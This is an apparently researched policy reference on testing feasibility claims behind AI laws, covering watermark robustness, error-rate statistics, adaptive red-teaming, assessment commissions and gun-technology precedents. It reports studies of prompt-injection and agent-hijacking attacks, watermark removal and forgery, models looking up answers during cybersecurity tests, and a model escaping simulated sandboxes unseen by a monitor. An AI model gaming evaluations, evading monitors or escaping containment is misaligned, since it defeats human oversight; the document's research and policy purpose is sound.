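1. Rewrite the claim so that it names the technique, task, population, threat model, error limits, cost and coverage.
2. Fix the pass mark.
3. Gather test data that the vendor has not seen.
4. Measure misses at a fixed false positive rate, on enough items to support the claim.
5. Let skilled testers study the technique and adapt their attacks to it.
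6. Test the whole system in use.
7. Publish the results, including the failures.

### Putting numbers into California's law

California's SB 942 requires a hidden disclosure in AI-made images that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. Nemecek and colleagues point out that neither this wording nor the EU's sets a numerical threshold, so a company with a weak watermark can say that it complies and nobody can check. A testable version for images might read:

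> The provider's free detector finds the hidden disclosure in at least 99% of a random sample of the service's images after any change on a published list, such as compression or cropping. It finds the disclosure in at least 90% after a skilled tester with the public detector and an ordinary computer has spent an hour on each image trying to remove it without visibly spoiling the picture. The detector flags at most one in 10,000 images that carry no disclosure. The service marks every image it produces, and marking adds no more than 1% to the cost of an image.

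The figures are examples that a legislature might change. The first looks attainable because Google's image watermark survived the most severe ordinary changes 99.72% of the time in Google's own tests, although the false positive rate was ten times the one proposed here.

The second is much harder to meet. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, a 2026 paper that proposes a rival method, applied a published removal attack to four existing image watermarks. The detectors' AUC fell below 0.1, which is far worse than guessing, because they rated the cleaned images as less likely to be marked than images that had never carried a mark. In principle, someone could find cleaned images by looking for unusually low scores, until attackers corrected for this.

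The same paper also tested forgery, which the California wording doesn't mention. With a single leaked watermarked image, a forger could add the mark to other pictures, and the detectors accepted almost all of the forgeries. A watermark could therefore be extraordinarily difficult to remove and still be easy to fake, so the testable version needs a limit on forgery too.

"Difficult" also has to mean something measurable, and time is a reasonable choice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, times how long its experts need to find a general way around an AI model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that this time increased roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts still found a way past every system they tested. Recording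 both the time taken and whether the experts succeeded shows that the safeguards improved but still failed in every system.

### A pass mark, and data that nobody has practised on

A test needs a pass mark set in advance, because testers who have seen the results can always choose one that the product meets. Australia's trial of age checks did not set one in advance. A test also needs to allow for an inconclusive result, because a small trial may not provide enough evidence for a pass or a fail.

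Testing on unseen data matters because a developer can adjust a product until it does well on familiar data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the photographs for its face recognition tests hidden from developers. Patrick Grother, who worked on those tests, called this the "gold standard" because it "reduces the opportunities to cheat", according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

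An AI system can also look up the answers during a test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reviewed records of models attempting 40 cybersecurity exercises. It found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved an exercise by finding a solution online, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had done the same. Keeping the test data secret from the vendor is therefore not enough if the product can search the internet during the test.

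When Ofcom was still considering independent tests of tools that detect abuse and terrorism content, it wanted the test data to include illegal material, ordinary posts and extra "near-neighbours", which are harmless items that resemble the target. Examples are adult pornography in a test for child abuse images and religious writing in a test for terrorist propaganda. Ofcom also expected to include more illegal material than a real service would carry, because a realistic sample might contain almost none.

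Both choices are sensible, but adding more illegal items inflates the share of flags that are correct, so testers must recalculate that share using a realistic base rate. It doesn't bias the false positive or false negative rate. Adding near-neighbours raises the false positive rate above what ordinary traffic would produce, so testers should report that rate separately for each kind of harmless item.

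Ofcom noted that few collections of child abuse images exist, and that a vendor may already have trained its tool on much of the available material. It could not fully solve this problem, but one remedy it suggested was to run further tests on data collected after the vendor had submitted the tool. The same approach would suit AI detectors and age checks, for which new material is far easier to obtain.

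### How many clean trials are enough?

A vendor can make a detector miss less by moving its threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting. NIST compares face recognition products this way. In its March 2026 report, one product failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person when its threshold allowed one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

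A claim about rare errors takes a surprisingly large number of trials. Suppose that a tool's true false positive rate is *p*. The chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent harmless items is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 300 items therefore supports a claim of at most 1 error in 100. To support the rate of 1 in 10,000 in the California example, testers would need about 30,000 unmarked images and no false alarms. A clean run of 10,000 is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000.

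With one false alarm, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 images to support the same claim. They should decide on the number of images beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding images until the figures look good.

Retries also weaken the result. A tool whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If its vendor could try three times a year on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If a register listed only the passes, readers would not see the failed attempts.

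The rule also assumes that the items are independent and typical of real use. Thirty thousand messages from thirty people contain much less information than one message from each of 30,000 people. Testing Workado's AI detector on more academic abstracts would not have supported the company's claim about it, because abstracts are not typical of the text it would be used on.

Face recognition is easier to test because testers can compare every photograph with every other one. Photographs of 2,450 different people make about 3 million pairs, which is how many comparisons, all without a false match, are needed to support a false match rate of one in a million. The pairs are not independent, since each face appears in 2,449 of them, so a careful tester would use many more people. A detector that judges one message at a time needs a separate message for each test.

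### Letting the attackers adapt

The number of trials without a successful attack can't show that a defence is robust, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. In a fixed test, the evaluator tries a list of known attacks and counts how many succeed. An adaptive test, in which skilled people learn how the defence works, look for its weak points and revise their attacks when they fail, is closer to what a motivated offender would do.

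A defence that stops a standard list of attacks can fail against an attack adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop people from misusing language models or planting hostile instructions in what the models read. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Against two of the defences, a standard list of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

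Government testers found the same pattern on a smaller scale. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as answering email. The attacks were hostile instructions hidden in material the agent had to read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that CAISI and AISI designed for the agent's model worked 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

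CAISI then repeated each attack 25 times, since a model may respond differently each time. The average success rate across five hostile tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked in every case. The 80% rate therefore implies that some tasks were much harder to trigger than others, but the average doesn't show which ones. This matters greatly because the attack that usually works might send a harmless email or run a malicious program.

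*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with some of the best scores on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. Because testing every case would have cost too much, that figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. It therefore overstates how often an average case would fail, but it is still good evidence that rankings from fixed tests can mislead buyers.

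Privacy techniques show similar weaknesses. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether particular data was in a training set. One defence reduced a simple attack's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but an adapted attack reached 0.694. A regulator who saw only the first result might accept that the data was safe.

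Adaptive testing can also make a technique look less useful than it is. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. That is the right standard for a claim of security against everybody. But a law may need only to stop ordinary users, and a defence that takes an expert two days to break may do that well. The report of an adaptive test should therefore state who attacked, what they knew about the defence, whether they could see its scores and how long they worked. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of several defences used together, usefully identifies the one defence it did not attack adaptively for lack of resources, so that readers don't mistake an untested defence for a strong one.

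The 3/*n* rule is also hard to apply here, because a method that removes the mark from one image will often remove it from the next. If 30 images each survived an hour's attack, which would take 30 hours of skilled work, the results would be closely linked. They would therefore support the 90% figure in the California example less strongly than the rule suggests. Adding testers with different skills would provide more information than adding images.

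### The whole system, and the failures

A component may pass a test while the product built around it fails. NIST says one of its fingerprint tests covers the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself", so the result doesn't account for a dirty scanner or a clerk who ignores a warning. In Australia, some platforms let children repeat an age check until they passed, which no test of a single scan would have revealed.

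The size of the system tested can matter as much as its human operators. In the membership inference study, another defence limited the best adaptive attack to an AUC of 0.523 when the model's vocabulary had 12,000 tokens. At the vocabulary size used in real products, the AUC was 0.725. Testers who can't try the full system should state the largest version they tested.

Publishing failures keeps vendors from promoting one good result out of many, and keeps testers from leaving the worst products out of an average, as happened in Australia. Some details have to stay private, because unlimited queries help attackers. Nemecek and colleagues propose letting outside auditors submit test content through a restricted connection and recording the scores in a public register. That would give lawmakers the error rates without giving everyone a tool for practising attacks.

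### Testing the word "cannot"

To test a claim that a technique cannot work, an auditor first asks which sense of feasibility the speaker denies. If the claim rests on a theorem, the auditor then lists the theorem's assumptions and compares each with what the rule would require. For example, the impossibility theorem for strong watermarks doesn't cover a forger who needs one exact document.

A true theorem may also apply to only one kind of design. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) concerns hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Earlier work had proved that a defence operating inside the model's own handling of text can't reduce successful attacks to zero. The paper keeps such a defence but adds a separate, formally proved boundary on what outside text can authorise. In its tests, even attackers with full inside knowledge could not make the system authorise an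 action, though they sometimes changed the form of an answer, for instance into a haiku. The earlier proof still holds for the text defence, but the claim that no defence can stop hidden instructions from authorising actions is false of this design. The paper's own team built the attackers, so an outside team should repeat the test before a law relies on it.

The search for a working example should extend beyond the companies that object to the rule. Rival firms, university laboratories and other countries' regulators may already have one. The objector may have one too, as Nvidia did with chip location. If the search finds nothing, one can conclude only that nobody had demonstrated the technique by that date, with the money and effort spent until then.

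If the obstacle is cost, testers can estimate when it might disappear. Suppose that a technique costs *C*, that a firm can afford *B*, and that the cost halves every *h* years. The technique becomes affordable after

*h* log₂(*C*/*B*) years.

A check that costs 16 times too much would become affordable in four years if its cost halved every year, or in two if it halved every six months. Past prices may be a poor guide to how fast the cost will fall, so the estimate should be a range.

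### Three ways to organise the testing

NIST's face recognition tests are probably the best working model for measuring error rates. Developers fit their software to a standard interface, run it on a sample package to confirm that it behaves the same on their computers and NIST's, then encrypt it and send it to NIST, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) explains for one test. NIST then runs every product on the same hidden images. The main tests are always open, and a developer can submit a new version every four months. The March 2026 report covered more than 350 algorithms, so a government can compare products and see whether the field is improving.

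This kind of testing works for face matching because the task is well defined and has a common interface. General AI models are harder to compare. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme that tests them on hidden data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside experts can supply the datasets, and the published scores will include a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and none of the initial tasks concerns watermarks or the other safety techniques that AI laws rely on.

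Open challenges are better at finding unexpected weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but that is a very low bar given an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. The more useful result is that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. A testing body with little money could therefore develop attacks against the most robust product and then try them on the rest.

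An audit of the developer's own documents is the cheapest method, and the one Ofcom recommended.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing tests on hidden data | Error rates that people can compare across products and years | Deliberate attacks, and failures outside the component tested |
| Open challenge | Weaknesses that the developer did not foresee | How often ordinary users would meet them, and attacks that nobody tried |
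| Audit of documents | Missing safeguards, unsuitable test data and gaps in the developer's reasoning | The true error rate, if the developer's evidence is poor |

The California example would need the first two. NIST-style tests could measure the detection and false positive rates, and a timed challenge could test removal and forgery. Researchers have started building the common tools. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark for image watermarks, notes that a leading earlier benchmark included 20 attacks but only three watermarks. *WARP* covers many more of both. But developers can tune their products to a public benchmark, so it can't replace the hidden data or the attackers.

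### How long a finding lasts

A test result applies to the versions tested, both of the technique and of whatever it was tested against. Ofcom expected to replace its test data regularly because the tools and the content people post would change. A test report should therefore give the date, the versions tested, and the events that would call for another test, such as a new generation of models or a published attack.

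A finding that a technique works can weaken, as the monitoring of AI agents shows. One AI model typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties this relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

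One of those properties is that a model has to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, which gives a monitor reasoning to read. Earlier models could solve mathematics problems without written steps only if the problems would take a strong competition student no more than about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 40-minute problems without written steps, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

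AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% is the better measure of what the model can do when it tries, and the 16% of how often it would do so when told to. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Monitoring is still useful, but a law based on its performance against earlier models would rely on outdated figures.

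Negative findings can also become outdated. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has a given property, such as never crashing on certain inputs. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years, and it was once fair to call the technique too expensive for ordinary software. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would make it much cheaper. He argued that even if an AI model writes nonsense, a small, trusted checking program will reject any proof that is wrong.

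Ten months later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built from those libraries, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V chips. RISC-V is much less widely used than the x86 design and easier to model, so a critic could have objected that the result would not carry over to most computers. Eight days later, the security firm Zellic published a proof covering the whole run of an x86 program. Leip (2026) believes it is the first of its kind, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

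The old claim about cost is therefore out of date for properties that people can state exactly. But it would be an overstatement to say that AI can now prove software safe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells verification, explains that a proof covers only the model of the system and the specification somebody wrote for it. Deciding what to prove is increasingly the expensive part. A legislator who rejected mandatory proofs in 2025 because of their cost has reason to reconsider them, starting with which properties a rule could define.

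## How could a legislature commission a feasibility assessment and tie the law to it?

In the act that creates a duty, a legislature can also specify who will order and pay for a feasibility test, how the testers will get access to the technique, and what happens once they report. Without these provisions, even a sound test may have no effect on the law. Two American gun laws included some of them, making a duty take effect only after an official finding about a technology. Both ran into problems that drafters of AI laws could avoid.

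### Who could do the work?

Lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union can already turn to at least seven bodies for a feasibility assessment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and enlarged its science and technology team in 2019. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes short briefings for the British Parliament. STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament, commissions studies of new technology. The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's in-house science service. The other three are the National Academies, NIST with its AI centre CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

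| Body | Answers to | Runs its own tests? | Usual pace | Access to companies' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Congress | Rarely | A year or more | Strong rights over federal agencies, few over companies |
| National Academies | Their own members, but a sponsor pays for each study | Sometimes, with a laboratory's help | 18 months to two years | Whatever sponsors and companies provide |
| NIST and CAISI | US Commerce Department | Yes | Weeks to months per test | Mostly voluntary |
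| POST | British Parliament | No | A few months | Published work and interviews |
| AISI | British government | Yes | Weeks to months per test | Mostly voluntary |
| STOA | European Parliament | No, it hires researchers | Months to a year | Published work and interviews |
| Joint Research Centre | European Commission | Yes | Varies widely | Some, through the Commission's legal powers |

Bodies that answer to a legislature rarely run tests, and most bodies with laboratories answer to a government that may have proposed the law being assessed. A government can also change what its laboratory works on. In February 2025, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness, though both institutes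 still test models.

Bodies outside the executive are vulnerable to funding cuts. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, though Congress kept it roughly level. The National Academies laid off staff the same year after federal agencies cancelled contracts.

The strongest right of access is in Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Commission may use this power only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, so it doesn't help a parliament that is still deciding whether to impose a duty.

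No single body has all the independence, laboratories and access that an assessment needs, so a legislature would do better to divide the work. For example, GAO could write the question and supervise the study while NIST ran the tests. The National Academies' study of gun markings was divided somewhat like this, with government scientists taking the measurements and an independent committee drawing the conclusions.

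### The office that Congress stopped funding

Congress once had a body for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, after disputes over a supersonic airliner and an antimissile system in which members had depended on the administration and interested companies for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office and approved its studies. Its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one, which made it harder for either party to dismiss them as advocacy.

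Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own staff. The office had about 200 employees, cost about $22 million a year and had few supporters outside Washington. Critics said that its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also resented its studies of missile defence, though it is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the wish to save money. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget did not fund it, and the office closed in September 1995.

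Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House rejected an attempt to do so in 2018. The next year House appropriators approved $6 million, but the Senate did not agree. The National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked to study the question, recommended strengthening the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Research Service instead. GAO's larger team now fills part of the gap, which gives members a reason to think the old office is no longer needed. But GAO mostly synthesises existing evidence, as the old office did, and a claim about a detector's error rate usually needs a new test.

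An even split between the parties may have protected the office's reports from bias, but its budget was still vulnerable. If an assessment depends on next year's appropriation, a legislature can easily cancel it by withholding the money, without repealing any law.

### What reviewers conclude depends on what they see

Recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show the value of access. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made eight numbered claims to support its view that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting on aims the developer did not intend. The public got a redacted version, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

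The three METR researchers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public version could have overestimated monitoring, a safety technique that a future law might rely on.

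Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company's feedback led only to minor changes. Still, they saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write in its internal report and could not check it against the underlying records.

An outsider can find mistakes by reading documents alone. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and the sample was small. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

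On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). In November METR published two documents from a study with much greater access than the October review had. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a finding that a regulator would want to know about.

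The other document shows that giving a reviewer access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they can tell how much those conclusions depend on evidence they haven't seen.

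The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this isn't enough, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If the result depends on the reviewers' judgement, other experts need to see the evidence to dispute it. This argument is weaker for a watermark or an age check, because a legislature can set a numerical pass mark for these and publish the error rates without revealing the company's secrets.

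### Nine clauses for a commission

Take the test of image watermarks sketched above, which measured detection, deliberate removal, forgery and cost. A legislature that wanted somebody to run it could write a commission with nine clauses:

1. *Question.* The commission names the technique, the task and the threat model, and asks for separate answers on reliability, robustness and cost. A favourable answer on cost then can't hide a poor one on robustness.
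2. *Pass marks.* The legislature sets them before testing starts, because the number of errors that people should tolerate is a political choice. Australia's trial of age checks left this choice open and still called the technology effective. The assessor reports a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result for each mark.
3. *Access.* Companies must supply a working system, technical documents and past test results, and face a fine if they refuse. Testing a tool that looks for child abuse images also requires a legal exemption.
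4. *Conflicts of interest.* Nobody may join the assessment team who sells the technique, certifies products that use it or works for a company that the law will regulate. In a small field this excludes some of the best experts, but they can still give evidence in public.
5. *Budget.* The act itself provides the money for the first assessment and the first retest. Australia, for comparison, set aside A$6.5 million for its trial.
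6. *Deadline.* Twelve months is a reasonable default. Britain's message-scanning projects had only five, and their evaluators never got to test the tools. An interim report at six months would tell legislators whether companies were cooperating.
7. *Publication.* The public and the legislature receive the report on the same day. Companies may correct factual errors, but the report prints their comments and lists the resulting changes. The assessor may withhold trade secrets and instructions for attacks if it describes what it withheld and whether its conclusions depend on it.
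8. *Dissent.* Any member of the team may publish a minority opinion that explains what evidence would change their mind. Dissenters get a hearing this way without being able to block a finding.
9. *Retest date.* The assessor repeats the test after two years, or sooner if somebody publishes a successful attack or a new generation of models appears.

A company is most likely to resist the access and publication clauses, and a voluntary arrangement can't guarantee either. METR had greater access because Anthropic chose to grant it, and Anthropic could reverse that decision. A legislature would need to write both clauses into law before it knew which findings would be embarrassing.

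### Five ways to link a duty to a finding

A feasibility assessment is only advice unless legislators give it legal effect. They can do this in several ways, which differ most in what happens if the assessor reports late or not at all.

| Link | How it works | If no report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | The duty applies as far as the technology allows | Companies, regulators and courts argue about what is feasible |
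| Certification trigger | The duty starts after an official finds that the technique is ready | The duty never starts |
| Staged standards | A modest duty applies first, and each favourable finding makes it stricter | The duty stays at its current level |
| Sunset | The duty ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The duty lapses |
| Forcing deadline | A strict duty starts on a set date whether or not the technology exists | The duty starts anyway |

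If a duty takes effect only once it is certified as feasible, a company that dislikes the duty gains from delay. A fixed deadline makes delay hurt the company instead, but it may also punish everyone for failing to do something impossible. The Clean Air Act of 1970 combined the two approaches by setting a fixed date that could be postponed once.

The links can also serve different parts of a law. The EU's code on marking AI content requires two kinds of mark only while no single technique meets the legal requirements, so a technique that met them all would change the duty without a new law. A sunset clause suits an intrusive measure such as message scanning, which should end if the legislature does nothing. It suits a watermarking duty less well, because companies would have little reason to invest in a system that might soon be unnecessary.

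### New Jersey waited for a smart gun

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law on personalised handguns, or "smart guns", which only an authorised user can fire. It required dealers in the state to stop selling almost every other kind of handgun about three years after officials found that a smart gun was on sale anywhere in the United States. Legislators hoped to reward invention, but they also gave opponents of gun control a reason to stop the first sale. In 2014 a Maryland dealer dropped plans to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked with a matching wristwatch, after receiving death threats.

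New Jersey's attorney general decided that year that the Armatix didn't meet the law's definition, so the duty did not start. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm welcomed the result. NRA-ILA (2014) pointed out that the pistol cost $1,800 and fired only a small .22 calibre round, and argued that a ban on other handguns would conflict with the Supreme Court's protection of guns in common use. The organisation generally opposes such laws, but it was right that one expensive product did not show that the technology could replace every handgun.

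In 2019 the state replaced that law with a milder one. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019) shows that the new act set up a seven-member commission to write performance standards and keep a list of approved smart guns. Within 60 days of the first listing, every dealer must stock and display at least one approved model, according to NRA-ILA (2023). Dealers may still sell ordinary handguns, so a single favourable finding now has much smaller consequences.

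Progress was still slow. The governor signed the act in July 2019 but named four commission members only in April 2021 (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). The commission began meeting in 2022 and approved its standards on 23 June 2023. According to its official page, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*, it is still creating the process for listing a gun. Slow work by officials was enough to hold up the duty, without anyone having to prove that smart guns were infeasible.

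The law requires an accredited independent laboratory to do the testing but lets the applicant propose which one, according to Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023). This is a weakness because laboratories that want more business have a reason to please manufacturers.

### California asked the wrong question first

California's microstamping law shows what can happen when officials certify something other than feasibility. The 2007 law required new semiautomatic pistol models to print engraved codes on cartridge cases once the state's Department of Justice certified that patents did not restrict the technology. The department did so in May 2013. That certification did not show that the technique worked or that a factory could produce it, and no manufacturer brought a microstamping pistol to market. Older models stayed on sale, while the state approved almost no new ones for about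 a decade.

The gun industry sued, arguing that compliance was impossible. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled that courts could not strike down a law because compliance was impossible, though impossibility might excuse someone from obeying it in a particular case. The court did not decide whether microstamping worked. A federal judge blocked the requirement in March 2023, finding that it probably violated the right to bear arms.

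That September California replaced the single certification with stages. According to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping*, the duty starts only after the department has made two findings, on whether the technology is viable and whether it is commercially available. The codified text on FindLaw required the department to begin investigating viability by 1 March 2025, and to set performance standards only if it found the technology viable. The department made that finding on 18 July 2025. The second finding is due by July 2027, and the duty could apply to new pistols from January 2028, according to CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*.

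The new questions are much better, but "viability" can still mean more than one thing. The campaign group Smoking Gun quotes the department's report as finding that engraved firing pins leave a legible code "with regularity", even after repeated firing. The group says this refutes the industry's claim that microstamping isn't "ready for prime time". The finding addresses doubts about ordinary wear, but not about deliberate removal. CAT Outdoors, a website for gun owners, emphasises that a sharpening stone can remove the code. A code that a determined criminal can file off might still help police to trace guns whose users never think of it, just as a weak watermark can label images when nobody tries to remove it.

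The two findings also leave the final decision with one department, and the duty is delayed if that department misses the 2027 date. California has separated the questions that the 2007 law conflated, but it still needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers them.

### A model provision

The following wording is this reference's own proposal, not the text of any law. It assumes that the act requires watermarking and sets the pass marks in a schedule (an annex).

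> 1. *Duty.* From the start date, a provider must mark its AI-generated images to the standard in the Schedule.
> 2. *Assessment.* The legislature's audit office must appoint an independent assessor within three months of this Act. The assessor must report within a further twelve months whether any available technique meets each pass mark in the Schedule, at a cost that the providers covered can afford. This Act provides the money for that report and the first retest.
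> 3. *Access.* The assessor may require any provider to supply systems, documents and test data. A provider that refuses may not rely on infeasibility as a defence.
> 4. *Publication.* The assessor must publish its report, any dissent and the companies' comments. It may withhold trade secrets and instructions for attacks, but must describe what it withheld and state whether its conclusions depend on it. No company may veto publication.
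> 5. *Effect.* If a technique passes, the start date is six months after the report. If none passes, or the result is inconclusive, the interim duty applies and the assessor must test again within a year.
> 6. *Interim duty.* The provider must use the best technique that the assessor has tested, or any recognised technique if there is no report, and publish its error rates.
> 7. *Late report.* If the report is late, the interim duty applies and the legislature must hold a public hearing within 60 days.
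> 8. *Review.* The assessor must retest every two years. This Act expires after eight years unless the legislature renews it.

The interim duty is meant to prevent New Jersey's problem by requiring companies to act even during a delay. It suits watermarks because an imperfect one does little harm if nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine. An interim duty would be dangerous for message scanning, where a bad tool could expose innocent people's messages, so a scanning law should delay the duty until a technique passes.

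The provision also cannot bind a future legislature, which could amend the act or ignore the hearing. But members would have to do so openly, whereas Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by leaving its funding out of a budget.

### Can a demand for evidence become a way to delay?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that opponents of regulation have often asked for more evidence to avoid action. It cites a cancer doctor who urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The paper is also concerned about sincere requests, because the evidence itself is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of accident until it happens.

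"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by making them register models or document risks. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 such process measures. It also compares Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States, none of which fully required independent risk assessments as of February 2025.

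One of their targets was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others, who wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence about risk. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones too vague to tell when anyone had reached them. They also reported that five of its authors, including a vice-president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies, had not disclosed ties to businesses. These ties were relevant to policymakers deciding how far to trust the argument, but don't refute it.

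The two sides had moved closer by the following year. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as use it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up that work. Stanford HAI's summary adds that policymakers should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The remaining dispute is largely over what to require while the evidence is incomplete.

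California offers a partial test. After vetoing SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended more transparency and outside scrutiny. State Senator Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which became law three months after the report. The call for evidence led to a law within a year of the veto, but that law consists mostly of process rules and leaves out SB 1047's stricter duties, which gives Casper's worry some support.

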